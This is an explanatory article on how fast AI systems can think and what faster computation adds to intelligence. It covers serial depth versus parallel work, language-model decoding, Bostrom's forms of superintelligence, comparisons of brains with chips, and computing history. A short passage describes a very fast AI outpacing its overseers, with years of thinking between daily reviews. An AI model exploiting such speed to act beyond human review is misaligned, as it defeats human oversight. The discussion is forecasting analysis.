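# Physical limits on the speed of AI thinking, and what raw computing speed adds to intelligence

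## What it means for a machine to think faster

The speed of AI thinking is the rate at which an AI system performs the computation behind its answers, plans and decisions. Forecasters have been interested in it for decades, mostly because electronic switches work millions of times faster than nerve cells. They reason that if a machine could think as a person does, a better machine could soon do the same thing thousands or millions of times faster. A year of human thought would then take about nine hours at a thousandfold speed-up, or half a minute at a millionfold speed-up.

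That reasoning conflates two questions. The first is how fast physics allows a thinking machine to run, which depends on switches, wires, memory and heat, and on how much of the thinking has to happen in sequence. The second is how much better the answers get, or how much sooner they arrive, when the machine runs faster. A program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe will make the same moves on a faster chip, only earlier. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used the game to show that computing speed could in principle grow without limit in a world where intelligence could not increase any further.

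In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly distinguish between how much computing power will exist at a given time and how that power will translate into capabilities. They find the amount of computing power easier to forecast, because it has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer. They call the second question hard to answer.

### Adding eight numbers

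"Fast" can mean several things for a computer, as adding the numbers from 1 to 8 shows. Adding them one after another gives 3, then 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and finally 36. This takes seven additions, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before. Lecture slides from UC Riverside show how to add neighbouring numbers in pairs instead. The first round gives 3, 7, 11 and 15, the second gives 10 and 26, and the third gives 36. This also takes seven additions, but the four in the first round don't depend on one another, so four people working at the same time could finish the sum in three steps.

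Total work is the number of operations in a computation, which is seven for both methods. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which is seven for one method and three for the other. (Computer scientists usually call these work and span.) Parallel processing means doing independent operations at the same time, so serial depth limits how much it can speed up a computation. When adding numbers, extra processors stop helping once there are half as many processors as numbers (University of Washington course slides, 2012), so a fifth person would have nothing to do in the example above.

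The largest possible speed-up for a sum grows with the number of items in it, according to lecture notes from NYU. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but these fit into 20 rounds if the numbers are added in pairs, so a machine with half a million adding circuits could in principle finish about 50,000 times faster than a machine with one.

A processor's clock rate is the number of timing pulses per second that pace it, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion pulses per second. Suppose an adding circuit runs at one gigahertz and needs four pulses to finish an addition. Its latency, the time from the start of an operation to its result, is four nanoseconds (billionths of a second). But many such circuits work like an assembly line, taking in a new pair of numbers at every pulse while earlier pairs are still being added. If this one does, it completes a billion additions per second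 once the line is full.

A machine's instruction throughput is the number of elementary operations that all its parts together complete per second. The unit for additions and multiplications of real numbers is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which is the usual measure of AI computing power. Three versions of the imaginary machine would take the following times to process the eight numbers.

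| Machine | Peak throughput | One after another | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit at 1 GHz | 1 billion FLOP/s | 28 nanoseconds | 15 nanoseconds |
| Four circuits at 1 GHz | 4 billion FLOP/s | 28 nanoseconds | 12 nanoseconds |
| Four circuits at 2 GHz | 8 billion FLOP/s | 14 nanoseconds | 6 nanoseconds |

Adding three circuits to the imaginary machine quadruples its FLOP/s but does not speed up the sum in which each step depends on the last. The speed of that sum depends on the machine's serial speed, which is the number of steps it can take per second when each step needs the result of the one before. At one gigahertz, the machine can take 250 million such steps per second, a quarter of its clock rate, and it could take no more with a million circuits. So a machine's FLOP/s can increase enormously while its longest chains of reasoning run no faster.

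### How a language model writes

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, use both kinds of computation. They read and write text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model writes as a loop. The model runs all the text so far, meaning the user's request plus whatever it has already written in reply, through every layer of its neural network once. This is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The loop then repeats with the longer text.

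In mathematical terms, the model treats the probability of a whole text as a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The last factor cannot be used to choose the last token until all the earlier tokens exist. Jin (2026) explains in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that n tokens therefore take n serial steps, and the waiting time grows with the length of the text regardless of how much parallel hardware is available.

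There are partial ways around this. A model can check existing text much faster than it can write new text, because it can process all the existing tokens in a single pass. Speculative decoding uses this difference. A smaller, faster model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the part that passes the check. Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order and fill in several blanks per pass. According to Jin, they have difficulty matching the quality of ordinary models unless they take many passes, which reduces the time saved.

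The computation inside a single forward pass is much more like the sum in pairs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the serial depth of several models, counting long sums by rounds of pairing, as above. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one forward pass takes at most 11,662 dependent steps, even at the greatest text length the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound. The total work is much larger, at more than 50 billion operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for each token.

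A forward pass is therefore very broad and fairly shallow, and the token loop runs these passes one after another. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model could contain a chain of up to 11.7 million dependent steps. This count assumes as many processors as the computation can use, so it does not give the running time on any real chip.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, as opposed to learn. An operator can increase it by having the model write out longer reasoning before it answers, which adds serial depth, or by running many copies in parallel, which adds total work but hardly any depth. Genewein and colleagues list both methods, which they call depth and breadth, among the advantages machines have over brains.

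### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary for the forecasting question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Its third chapter distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass ours. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, organised so that their joint performance across many very general fields far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. (These wordings follow the EA Forum entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*.) The usual comparison for quality is the gap between people and other animals, since a dog could not work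 through a geometry proof however much time it had.

Bostrom illustrates speed with a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain built from detailed scans of its tissue. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. Bostrom also imagines the emulation watching a friend drop a teacup, which at ten thousand times human speed would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. That estimate is somewhat long, because a cup falls one metre in a little under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter.

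The example assumes a gain in serial speed, because it speeds up everything in the mind by the same factor, including every chain of thought in which one idea has to come before the next. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares this with collective superintelligence, its parallel counterpart. Adding minds helps only where the task splits into parts, and the minds then have to communicate, which takes time. One person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide therefore suggests that a comparable fast mind could do at least as well as a collective at any task the collective could do. A possible exception is that a group often brings together more varied knowledge and approaches than any one person has.

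Quality is harder to quantify, and there is no agreed definition of a tenfold increase in it. Bostrom did not regard speed as the most important advantage. In his earlier essay *Superintelligence* (2009), he called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines, but added that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more. In his later book, he also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a mind whose only advantage was speed might use it to design a better mind.

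Whether speed alone makes a mind more intelligent depends partly on its surroundings. Hutter finds that if an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, the interaction between them doesn't change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation and should decide better. But it also receives less new information per hour of its own thinking time, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

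### Why forecasters care

The task that forecasters worry about most is AI research. Hutter quotes an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out in 1996, and traces the idea back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines that think at human speed take over that research, they will run twice as fast after two years. Their next two years of work will then take one calendar year, the two after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by the end of which the speed would be infinite. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent literally infinite speed, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the process could go a very long way first.

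The argument holds only if end-to-end time shrinks along with thinking time. End-to-end time runs from setting a task to having a usable result, including the time taken by tools, tests, experiments and people. If a factory takes three months to make each new generation of chips, no doubling can take less than three months, however quickly the chips are designed.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how fast AI will progress. If AI speeds up AI research, and that research produces faster and more numerous AI systems, growth could be faster than exponential for a while. If each further gain in ability requires many times more computing power than the last, progress could stay slow despite all the new hardware. Their informal definition of artificial superintelligence includes speed. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem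 for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The other concern is whether people could keep up. Hutter expects that human observers of a much faster machine society could for a while record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind until their recording equipment was no longer adequate either. More recently, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, arrives at the same factor of ten thousand for digital minds running on hardware that already existed in 2025. At that speed, a machine whose supervisors reviewed its work once a day would have 27 years of thinking time between reviews.

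## Comparing neurons with transistors

The forecast that machines will think thousands or millions of times faster than people begins with a comparison between transistors and neurons. Transistors, the electronic switches in a processor, can turn on and off billions of times per second, while neurons, the nerve cells in a brain, fire a few hundred times per second at most. These figures are widely accepted, but people disagree about whether the ratio between them is any guide to the speed of thought.

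### How fast a brain runs

When a neuron fires, the voltage across its outer membrane jumps for about a millisecond. This spike travels along a fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gathered firing rates from the research literature. Some cells in slices of human brain tissue can average 338 spikes per second and briefly reach 453. In living brains, neurons usually fire between once every hundred seconds and ten times per second. Firing uses energy, which helps keep the rate low. One calculation from the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

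A neuron with a low average firing rate can still respond quickly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite a measurement in which a single optic nerve fibre marked the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. A signal takes on the order of another millisecond to cross a synapse, because it has to change from electrical to chemical and back. So the closest thing a brain has to a clock rate is probably between 100 and 1,000 steps per second, well above the average firing rate of its neurons. Spikes move at up to about 100 metres per second along thick, insulated axons and much more slowly along thin ones, whereas signals in a wire travel at more than half the speed of light.

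These delays add up, and the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, according to *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on how machines could imitate human limits. A person takes roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts. Going from two choices to four therefore adds about as much time as going from four to eight.

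### Ten bits per second

Results like Hick's let psychologists express human speed in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten such answers can single out one possibility among 1,024. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, used the example of a typist copying a handwritten text to explain the idea to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. There are on the order of 1,000 strings of letters that the typist might produce in the next second, so one second of typing conveys about ten bits.

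Zheng and Meister put together measurements of this kind from nearly a century of research. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard the typist strikes the keys. An expert types 120 words per minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, which gives:

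2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers might explain such a low figure, so the researchers also looked at feats in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which takes 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second.

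| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing between responses in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
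| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The entries differ by up to a factor of ten, so "ten bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the spread comes from the methods. For example, speakers appear to send information three times as fast as listeners receive it, which can't be right when both are following the same words. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) got a lower figure in a separate experiment, reported in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain a display was and how long people saw it, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the mental process that selects what to deal with next, at 3 to 4 bits per second.

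Zheng and Meister are puzzled by how much faster parts of the nervous system transmit information than the whole person does. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times per second at about two bits per spike, transmits roughly as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The retina sends a million signals to the brain at once, but people follow one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

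The main criticism is that the figure leaves out unconscious signals. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, made the point more strongly in a published comment. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise it in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

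Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the Rubik's cube to show how both sides can be right. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn only a few times per second. The measure counts those choices but leaves out the finger positioning, grip and corrections by touch and sight that each turn requires. Zheng and Meister's reply about unconscious processing concerns learning, so it doesn't answer an objection about keeping one's balance. Their example is that kittens raised among vertical stripes rewire their visual cortex, yet the change in the range of angles they see amounts to only about two bits.

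Ten bits per second is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast people make and express deliberate choices, but it does not measure how much computation each choice requires.

### How much work the brain does

Carlsmith tried to estimate that computation, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The question was how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. The simplest of the report's calculations counts spikes arriving at synapses and allows one arithmetic operation for each:

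10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Real synapses are more complicated. The effect of a spike rises and fades over time, and one estimate that Carlsmith discusses allows 40 operations per spike for this alone. A model would also have to compute when each neuron fires and how its connections change with learning. With these additions, Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He concludes that 10¹⁵ (a million billion) is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

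The computing power a machine would need to match a brain depends on how closely it would have to imitate biology. Published estimates for simulating a brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Neuroscientists don't yet know which details matter. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

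The uncertainty also runs in the other direction, because a number that is enough may be far more than necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. Besides doing arithmetic, a machine must store the data and move it to the arithmetic units in time, or those units stand idle.

If the central estimate is right, a brain does about as much computation per second as a single AI chip. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, notes that an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, also performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though it draws 700 watts and a brain draws about 20. The chip's clock runs millions of times faster than any neuron fires, but the brain matches the chip's total computation because it has hundreds of trillions of slow parts.

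### The argument from switching speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the argument. It compares a neuron's peak of about 200 spikes per second with a microprocessor's speed of about two billion cycles per second, a ten-million-fold difference. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and argued that processors only needed to run the brain's algorithm instead of spreadsheet software.

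Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more cautious version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that a transistor switches a billion times per second and a fast neuron spikes 100 times per second. They also allow for the possibility that one spike does as much work as 1,000 transistor operations:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

The book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, explains the figure of a thousand with a thought experiment about a crude model of the brain, in which every neuron is either firing or silent at any moment. One set of transistors could store which neurons are firing, and fixed wiring could determine which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at the speed of its transistors. It probably wouldn't think like a person, because real spikes vary in strength and timing, and with fixed wiring it could never learn.

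Yudkowsky and Soares make the comparison more elaborate by supposing that it takes hundreds of transistors to represent the state of one neuron, and that these must change 1,000 times in a row during each spike because every change depends on the one before. The machine could still complete 10,000 spikes in the time a neuron takes for one. The calculation doesn't cover what determines whether a neuron fires. On the website, they acknowledge that there is no consensus on how many transistors that would take, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than 1,000 switchings.

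The machine's estimated speed advantage depends on the inputs. It falls from 10,000 to 1,000 if a brain's basic step takes one millisecond instead of ten, and by another factor of 100, to ten, if each step also needs 100,000 switchings in a row instead of 1,000. With the book's figure of 100 spikes per second, the machine loses its advantage only if each spike takes ten million switchings in a row. The argument therefore holds even if these estimates are far off, as long as the machine has a circuit for every neuron and runs all of them at the same time, which is very different from how existing AI systems work.

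### Erdil's objection

Erdil began by considering what a chip does in one clock cycle, using the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip, as the example. The A100 runs at 1.41 GHz, so one cycle lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds, which is too short for the chip to do anything useful for a language model.

The chip first has to fetch numbers from a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip itself. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. The chip also needs time to set up each new piece of work. Because of these delays, an A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 cycles, to do even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation on grids of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's work. A multiplication large enough to use the chip's arithmetic units efficiently takes at least about 100 microseconds,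 or about 140,000 cycles.

A large language model has to do many of these in sequence. Erdil assumed about 100 layers with two multiplications each, where every multiplication needs the result of the one before:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

At that rate, each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make it generate any single text faster. Erdil therefore concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and proposed comparing brains and machines by the total computation they perform. On that measure, machine cognition would have overtaken human cognition once all the world's AI systems together performed many times more than about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, the total for eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

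The speed estimate is now out of date. Some services write thousands of tokens per second for a single user, as the section on today's language models explains. Erdil's own numbers also allow for speeds above the estimate. The 100-microsecond figure assumes an operator who keeps the whole chip busy to lower the cost per token. An operator who cared only about speed could split the work into smaller pieces across more chips. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. One commenter on the post also suggested that chips like those made by Cerebras could reduce delays drastically without performing many more operations per second.

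The comparison with people was also too strict. At Erdil's speed limit, a model writes fifty tokens, or about 37 words, per second. Adults read non-fiction at about four words per second (238 per minute, a figure that Xie and Alanwar quote), so the model writes more than nine times as fast as a person reads, and nearly 19 times as fast as the expert typist in the ten-bit calculation types. In the comments, Erdil agreed that AI systems can think faster than humans, though not by seven orders of magnitude. But Erdil maintained that the models of the time did not yet do so, if the quality of the thinking counts as well as its rate. Other commenters suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both humans and AI systems can do, and one estimated that the models of the time were 10 to 100 times faster on that basis.

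The part of the objection about clock rates still holds. Even at 1,100 tokens per second, an A100 would go through about 1.3 million clock cycles for each token, so its clock rate is a very poor guide to how fast it generates text. Erdil also observed that more capable models tend to need more time per token, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5, so a faster system isn't necessarily a more capable one. He argued that chess programs of the late 1990s, running on ordinary computers, could match the best human players only if they had far more time per move, although the processors in those computers were already vastly faster than neurons.

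### The 2025 dispute over the book

When the book came out, several readers called its passage on transistors badly wrong, objecting to the figure of 1,000 operations, and a long online argument followed. A neuron has a thousand or more synapses, each of which might require some arithmetic whenever signals arrive, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors. The critics therefore argued that a single spike could easily be equivalent to millions of transistor operations, and one wouldn't rule out billions.

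Defenders of the passage answered that it concerns serial depth, and that the critics were counting total work. Suppose a neuron weighs 1,000 inputs and adds them up. With enough circuits, a machine could do all 1,000 multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs, in ten rounds. If each multiplication or addition takes eight clock cycles, a typical figure for a multiplication, the whole calculation takes 88 cycles, even though it involves about 2,000 arithmetic operations and millions of transistors. A real neuron may do something more complicated, but 1,000 consecutive cycles allow for a much longer chain of operations.

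Another critic applied the claim to an actual chip, the H100, and calculated that it would need about a million clock cycles to simulate one step of 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others. The critic treated each step as a multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices, but a step only requires multiplying the matrix of connections by one column of numbers, the neurons' current activity. That takes about 100 million operations, 7,000 times fewer than in the critic's calculation. The example still shows why the book's figure doesn't apply to ordinary AI chips, which have far fewer arithmetic units than a brain has synapses and must reuse them.

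Reaction times suggest that the brain's chains of sequential steps are short. A commenter on Erdil's post took a response time of 300 milliseconds and subtracted about 100 for the signal to reach a limb and a few more for the trip from the eye. If each step from neuron to neuron takes a millisecond, fewer than 200 steps can occur in a row. People recognise what they see and choose a response within that limit, so much of the brain's computation must involve many steps in parallel and few in sequence. Such computation gains most from extra circuits. Longer deliberation chains many of these episodes together, and nobody knows how far those chains could be shortened.

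One reader who had called the passage false retracted that objection during the discussion. Another accepted the point about serial speed but noted that a machine running brain-like thoughts 10,000 times faster would have to do 10,000 times as much computation per second. A single AI chip is roughly comparable to a person in price and, by Carlsmith's estimate, in total computation, so the machine would need a very large cluster of chips. It is far from obvious that one such mind could outwit a whole society.

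The reader who changed position credited a commenter called Max H, who reached a similar ratio from power density, or power per unit of volume. Commenting under Erdil's post in 2024, Max H calculated that a high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the chip is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for a brain. Engineers usually use extra power to raise the clock rate until heat prevents further increases. Max H therefore thought that the brain runs far below the speed physics would allow, and that the same computation in silicon could use much more power and run much faster.

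These numbers give a ratio of 100,000, though in 2025 Max H gave a figure of roughly 10,000. Both figures depend on what is counted as the processor's volume. Including a heat sink five centimetres thick lowers the processor's power density to 20 watts per cubic centimetre and the ratio to 2,000. Power density measures energy use, and a device can use energy to do more things at once instead of doing each one sooner. The ratio therefore shows room for greater speed, but not how much a particular computation would gain.

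Max H attributed the brain's slowness to the limits of biology and evolution. Another participant replied that the brain trades speed for efficiency, because about 20 watts of power gives more intelligence when spread over a very large, slow memory than when concentrated in a small, fast one. Research on nerves supports this reply. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but makes spikes travel only about 40% faster. Doubling the speed of the brain's signals would therefore require axons four times as wide, which would use about four times as much energy.

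The two explanations are compatible, since brains evolved under a tight energy limit that a company with its own power station doesn't face. The ratio of switching speeds is therefore a rough bound on the speed of possible hardware. If about a thousand switchings in a row can do the work of a spike, the transistors of 2025 were already fast enough for a machine that thinks like a person but thousands of times faster. The ratio can't be used to work out how fast any existing AI thinks, because existing systems don't have a circuit for every connection and nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a human thought.

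Building such a machine would be expensive. A commenter on Erdil's post imagined hardware with a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion connections in a network the size of the 2020 language model GPT-3. It might run a million times faster than a brain, but it would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil doubted that a larger machine, with as many circuits as a brain has synapses, could run that fast, because signals would take too long to cross it. The commenter thought such hardware was possible but didn't expect anyone to build it, since the same silicon and electricity would earn more in slower machines that many users share.

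## How much faster each generation of computers has been

The processors in these comparisons run at a few billion cycles per second, as processors did in 2004. Computers have become far more powerful since then, almost entirely by doing more in each cycle. In the sixty years before 2004, most of the progress came from faster clocks.

### From ENIAC to an AI data centre

ENIAC, an electronic computer built for the US Army, went into service in 1946 with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. According to Drexel University's *The ENIAC*, its clock ran at 100,000 pulses per second (100 kilohertz), and an addition took 20 pulses, or 200 microseconds. It could therefore do 5,000 additions per second. The American Physical Society gives the same figure, and says ENIAC could do 360 multiplications of ten-digit numbers per second.

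Later computers are hard to compare with ENIAC because they did very different work. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) defined one unit of computing power as that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He compared early adding machines by their addition times. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also covers memory, input and output time, and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once). For later computers he used standard sets of test programs, and he linked all these measures into one index.

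Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus tested the result directly. A Dell PC with a 1.7 GHz processor did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications, each of three numbers, in 60 seconds. That made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, while the chained index gave 410 billion. The close match is reassuring for arithmetic, but it doesn't test the index on other kinds of work.

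On this index, the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. Growth sped up sharply around 1944, and by 2006 computing power was about two trillion times what it had been in 1850.

The table below uses the median machines of four decades from Nordhaus's series, with his units converted into instructions per second. Nordhaus rates the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer, at 150 million units, and by convention it performs one million instructions per second, so the table counts 150 units as one instruction per second.

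For 2026, the table has one chip and one data centre. Nvidia lists no clock rate for its Rubin chip, but its other figures imply one. The chip has 224 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Suppose that each has 128 circuits for 32-bit arithmetic, as in Nvidia's previous designs, and that each circuit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. Nvidia's figure of 130 trillion operations per second then gives:

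130 × 10¹² ÷ (224 × 128 × 2) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁹ cycles per second, or 2.3 GHz

The research group Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *Largest AI Data Center* puts that speed at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Its earlier forecast, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was 1.4 million, so the number is approximate.

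| Machine | Clock rate | Operations per second | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 100 kHz | 5,000 | Additions of ten-digit numbers | Drexel University, APS |
| Median computer, 1960s | 1 MHz | 20,000 | VAX-equivalent instructions | Nordhaus |
| Median computer, 1970s | 5.6 MHz | 500,000 | VAX-equivalent instructions | Nordhaus |
| Median computer, 1980s | 8 MHz | 1 million | VAX-equivalent instructions | Nordhaus |
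| Median computer, 1990s | 182 MHz | 270 million | VAX-equivalent instructions | Nordhaus |
| Dell PC, mid-2000s | 1.7 GHz | 3.2 billion | Additions of five-digit numbers | Nordhaus |
| Rubin chip, 2026 | about 2.3 GHz | 130 trillion | 32-bit additions and multiplications | Nvidia |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | same as its chips | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 8-bit additions and multiplications | Epoch AI |

The speedup from ENIAC to the computers of the 1960s was larger than it looks, because ENIAC's figure covers only additions, while the 1960s measure also includes the time spent reading input and printing results.

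### Faster clocks, then more circuits

The gain in speed from one machine to another is the ratio of their clock rates multiplied by the ratio of the operations they complete per cycle. This calculation works for ENIAC, the Dell PC and Rubin because the figures for all three are counts of simple arithmetic operations.

ENIAC to the PC: 17,000 (clock) × 37 (operations per cycle) ≈ 635,000

The PC to Rubin: 1.3 (clock) × 31,000 (operations per cycle) ≈ 41,000

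The first gain was about 19 doublings, 14 of which came from faster clocks. The second was about 15, with less than half of one from faster clocks. Only part of the factor of 37 comes from parallel processing, since ENIAC needed 20 cycles for a single addition and the PC completed almost two additions per cycle. The factor of 31,000 comes almost entirely from parallel processing, because Rubin has tens of thousands of arithmetic circuits working at once. A long chain of additions, each needing the result of the one before, would therefore run little faster on Rubin than on a PC from twenty years earlier, if it ran faster at all.

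Until around 2004, the speed of a single processor on standard test programs grew by more than 50% per year, or about a hundredfold per decade, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Then clock rates stalled, mainly because higher rates required too much power, and single processors improved much more slowly.

Serial speed kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, though far more slowly than total computing power. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) gives a benchmark score of 8.1 for a 3.2 GHz Intel Pentium 4 from February 2004. An Intel processor from July 2006 scored 11.4 at only 1.87 GHz, so it was 40% faster despite a 40% slower clock. By June 2011, a 2.9 GHz processor scored 31.7, almost four times the Pentium 4's score, but at the old rate of growth it would have been about 19 times. Designers got these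 gains by making processors complete more instructions per cycle and by adding fast memory to the chip.

The largest computers became faster by adding processors. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2006, performed 280.6 trillion operations per second with 131,072 processors. Each processor performed about two billion per second, no more than an ordinary PC could. AI data centres have added processors on a much larger scale. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The leading site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, and Colossus 2 was projected to have at least ten times that within two years. The computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown about fourfold per year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this mainly to larger clusters of chips.

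Such growth needs a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, can draw 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

### Why operation counts mislead

For a single processor, the usual formula is:

instructions per second = clock rate ÷ average number of cycles per instruction

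A count of instructions per second leaves out how much each instruction accomplishes. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an extreme case. It examined 200 million chess positions per second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) therefore rated it at three trillion instructions per second at chess. It managed only about a billion on any other task, because its special chips could only play chess.

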